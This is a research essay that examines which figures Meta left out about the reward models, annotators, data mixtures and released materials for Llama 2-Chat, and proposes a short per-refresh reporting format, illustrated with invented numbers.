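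Ghost Attention would also have changed the answers that annotators compared, so even with a complete list of reward model versions, readers would also need a list of changes to the chat model.

### Claims that need more measurements

Touvron and colleagues call reward model accuracy one of the most important indicators of how good the chat model will be, and say that, other things being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better chat model. To check this, a reader would need the accuracy of each reward model and human ratings of the chat model trained with it. Meta charted each chat model's win rate against ChatGPT, but not the accuracy of the corresponding reward model.

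The claim is worth checking, because Malik and colleagues later found that reward models with quite different benchmark scores could train similarly good chat models. Meta already had some of the evidence, since its annotators compared new chat models with old ones in each round of data collection, but the human evaluations it published compare finished models with those of other developers.

#### How much the annotators agreed

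Touvron and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed on the training comparisons. This matters because agreement limits how accurate a reward model can be. Meta must have measured it on at least some preference data, since Touvron and colleagues mention that annotators agreed more often when two answers clearly differed.

The agreement figures that Meta does publish come from evaluations of finished models. For safety, agreement between raters ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 depending on the batch, on a scale that corrects for chance, and averaged 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat's answers. That average is very high, but the raters only had to judge whether an answer broke the safety rules, and they agreed most about models that rarely did. Unsafe answers were much more common in the training data, where annotators often had to choose between two unsafe answers or two safe ones, and they probably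 agreed less often on those choices.

A simple calculation shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose two annotators judge the same pairs independently and choose the same answer in a share *a* of them. The highest accuracy any reward model could reach then lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The lower limit applies if some pairs are obvious and the rest are coin flips, and the upper limit if all pairs are equally hard.

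If annotators agreed on 68% of pairs, the highest possible accuracy would be between 68% and 80%, and Meta's helpfulness reward model, at 63.2%, would have had 5 to 17 points left to gain. If annotators agreed on only 54.5%, the limit would be 65%, and fresh data could have added at most about two points. The published accuracy is therefore consistent with either a mediocre reward model or a nearly perfect one.

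### Who labelled the data, and by what rules

Meta published only the combined number of helpfulness and safety comparisons in each batch, so the last one, with 249,356 comparisons, could have contained 25,000 safety comparisons or 125,000. The paper's figures of about 900,000 helpfulness samples and 100,000 safety samples don't show how Meta divided its comparisons, because those samples were for tuning the chat model.

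Readers can infer a little about how the safety data changed over time. In 18% of all the safety comparisons, only the chosen answer was safe, a share that mostly reflects the later, larger batches. Meta's test set gives more weight to the early weeks, because Meta took 1,000 examples from every batch regardless of size.

The safety reward model's published accuracies, overall and for each type of comparison, are consistent with each other only if 13% to 20% of the test set compared a safe answer with an unsafe one. The share would be about 17.5% if the other types (both answers safe, or both unsafe) kept their usual proportions. The early and late batches therefore probably contained similar shares of safe-versus-unsafe comparisons. This check is rough because Touvron and colleagues don't specify how many of each week's 1,000 test examples were about safety.

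#### The annotators

The entry tests are better documented than the workforce. One lasted 50 minutes and began with a grammar section that candidates had to pass with 90%. Another had 42 questions, some on sensitive topics, and required 80% agreement with Meta's criteria. But the published account omits how many people passed, how many worked on each batch, and how many left.

Changes in who did the annotation could have had a large effect. When Meta bought written answers for supervised fine-tuning, it found that different vendors and annotation platforms could lead to very different chat models. If the same was true of comparisons, switching vendors during the project could have made an older reward model less accurate on new batches, even if the chat model had stayed the same.

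It's also unclear how carefully anyone checked the comparisons. Meta employed content managers to approve, correct or reject annotations. Their checklist covered grammar, spelling and whether an answer followed the prompt, criteria that suit written answers better than choices between two existing ones. Touvron and colleagues give no rejection rate for comparisons.

Some training data may also have come from outside the weekly annotation. More than 350 people took part in red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Meta used the results for "model feedback training", among other things. This may mean training the reward models, but it isn't clear whether the 14 batches include the red-teaming conversations. If Meta used them for the reward models, a burst of red teaming could have changed the mix of prompts from one refresh to the next.

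#### Guidelines and mixtures

Meta did not publish earlier versions of its safety guidelines or the dates when they changed. Even a short list of the changes, with the week of each, would help readers separate the effects of the guidelines from those of the chat model. A new rule about medical advice, for example, should mostly affect accuracy on medical prompts.

Meta chose its published data mixtures after extensive experiments, but readers can't tell how much worse the rejected mixtures were. Another developer could pick any sensible mixture if they all came within half a point of each other, but should repeat the search on its own data if some were five points worse. It would also help to know whether Meta chose the mixtures by the reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons or by the quality of the resulting chat models.

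### What Meta released

In July 2023, Meta released the pretrained models and the final chat models, with code examples and a guide to responsible use. The paper's release list doesn't include the reward models, the human comparisons or the earlier chat models. The list covers only what Meta made available at launch.

Without these materials, outside researchers can't run the missing tests. They can collect comparisons of the finished chat model's answers and train their own reward model, but they can't measure how an early Meta reward model would have scored those answers, or collect new answers from RLHF-V1.

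Meta benefited from material of this kind that other organisations had already released. It trained its reward models partly on public comparisons and tested them against two public reward models.

Touvron and colleagues argue strongly for open release but don't explain why they left these parts out. Meta could have had good reasons. The comparisons were expensive, and the safety data contained many dangerous answers along with the prompts that produced them. Someone could also reverse a safety reward model's scores to search for the most harmful answers. These concerns apply less to the helpfulness data, and Meta could have released a sample of it from each week.

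### What Scialom remembered

Two interviews with Scialom, one recorded a few weeks after the release and the other about a year after it, help explain why some of these figures may not exist. He was speaking from memory, and more about the project as a whole than about any one refresh.

Scialom told Latent Space that the team began without knowing whether it needed 100,000, 1 million or 10 million annotations, or how often to retrain its models. Meta's first annotation project for RLHF had been a follow-up to Galactica, its language model for science, so the company had little experience of its own. The weekly schedule was therefore probably a practical choice rather than the result of a test. In 2024, Scialom said he still had no better idea of how much data was needed, but that the benefits hadn't levelled off yet.

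On the Super Data Science Podcast, he said that as a researcher he would have liked to test the effect of every choice, but on large projects each experiment cost too much. The team had to rely on intuition, look for quick ways to check it, and change course if necessary. This makes it less likely that Meta ran a full comparison with and without reward model refreshes but didn't publish it.

In the same interview, Scialom discussed a result that the team left unexplained. The 34-billion-parameter chat model did worse than the other sizes on a safety measure, and he confirmed that this was one of the main reasons for holding it back. He didn't know whether the evaluation or the fine-tuning was at fault. Meta preferred to release the other models rather than spend perhaps one to three more weeks finding out. The only reason given in the paper for holding the model back is a lack of time for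 red teaming.

That unexplained result is relevant to the reward models because the smaller chat models all trained on answers selected from the 70-billion-parameter model. If those answers had caused the problem, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models should have shown the same fault. It was therefore probably specific to the 34-billion-parameter model or its evaluation, but nobody outside Meta can check.

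### What Meta disclosed about later models

Meta's later papers fill some of these gaps for newer models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is clearer about the history of its reward models, and *CharacterFlywheel* has more detail on how its reward models performed.

| Information | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | *CharacterFlywheel* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model versions | Number not given | One in each of six rounds | Four dated versions from part of the project |
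| Training data for each version | Not given | All preference data available in that round | All data up to the version's date |
| Starting point | A chat model checkpoint | The pretrained network | Llama 3.1 70B |
| When Meta retrained | As new comparisons arrived | In each round | After deploying a new chat model |
| Old versions' accuracy on new batches | Not given | Not given | Given for four batches |

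For Llama 3, readers can at least reconstruct the order of events, but without round-by-round accuracy figures they still can't tell how much each refresh helped.

*CharacterFlywheel* describes a repeating cycle in which Meta deployed a chat model, gathered data from its conversations, trained reward models on that data and used them to train the next chat model. The paper also describes how Meta kept the data balanced. At least 10% of the selected conversations had to be at their first turn, and no single character could account for more than 3%. Meta also filtered pairs of answers by how much they differed in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to rely on those differences.

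Such rules make it easier to judge whether two batches are comparable. If Llama 2's safety and helpfulness data had followed similar fixed limits, a change in reward model accuracy would have had fewer possible causes. But the later paper's timeline is also incomplete. Its abstract describes deployments up to April 2025, while its introduction dates work on the 15 versions up to September 2025.

### The figures that would be enough

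Outsiders could judge a refresh from a short record. For each new reward model, the developer would name the batches it trained on, its starting point, the chat model that wrote the newest answers and the chat model later trained with it. The developer would then test the old and new reward models on the same held-out pairs from the newest batch and publish four counts, along with how often the annotators agreed on those pairs.

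This is how the results might look for one refresh, with invented numbers:

| Result on 2,000 held-out pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both reward models right | 1,120 |
| Only the new one right | 160 |
| Only the old one right | 100 |
| Neither right | 620 |

The new reward model is right on 1,280 pairs (64%) and the old one on 1,220 (61%). The three-point gap has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the new model is probably better on this batch. If annotators agreed on 68% of the pairs, the best possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%, so the new model still has room to improve. If agreement fell from one batch to the next, readers would know that the newer pairs were harder to judge.

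Even if Meta had refreshed both Llama 2 reward models after every batch, documenting the updates would have taken 28 short records of five figures each, or 140 figures in total. The paper's table of batch sizes and lengths already contains 70.

These records would show whether the new reward model was more accurate, but not whether it produced a better chat model. To test that, the developer would need to train two chat models at least once in the project, one with the old reward model and one with the new, using the same starting point and settings. People would then compare the two models' answers. At Lambert's estimate of about $6 each, 2,000 comparisons would cost about $12,000, plus the computing time for a second training run. The win rate would have a margin of error of about two percentage points.
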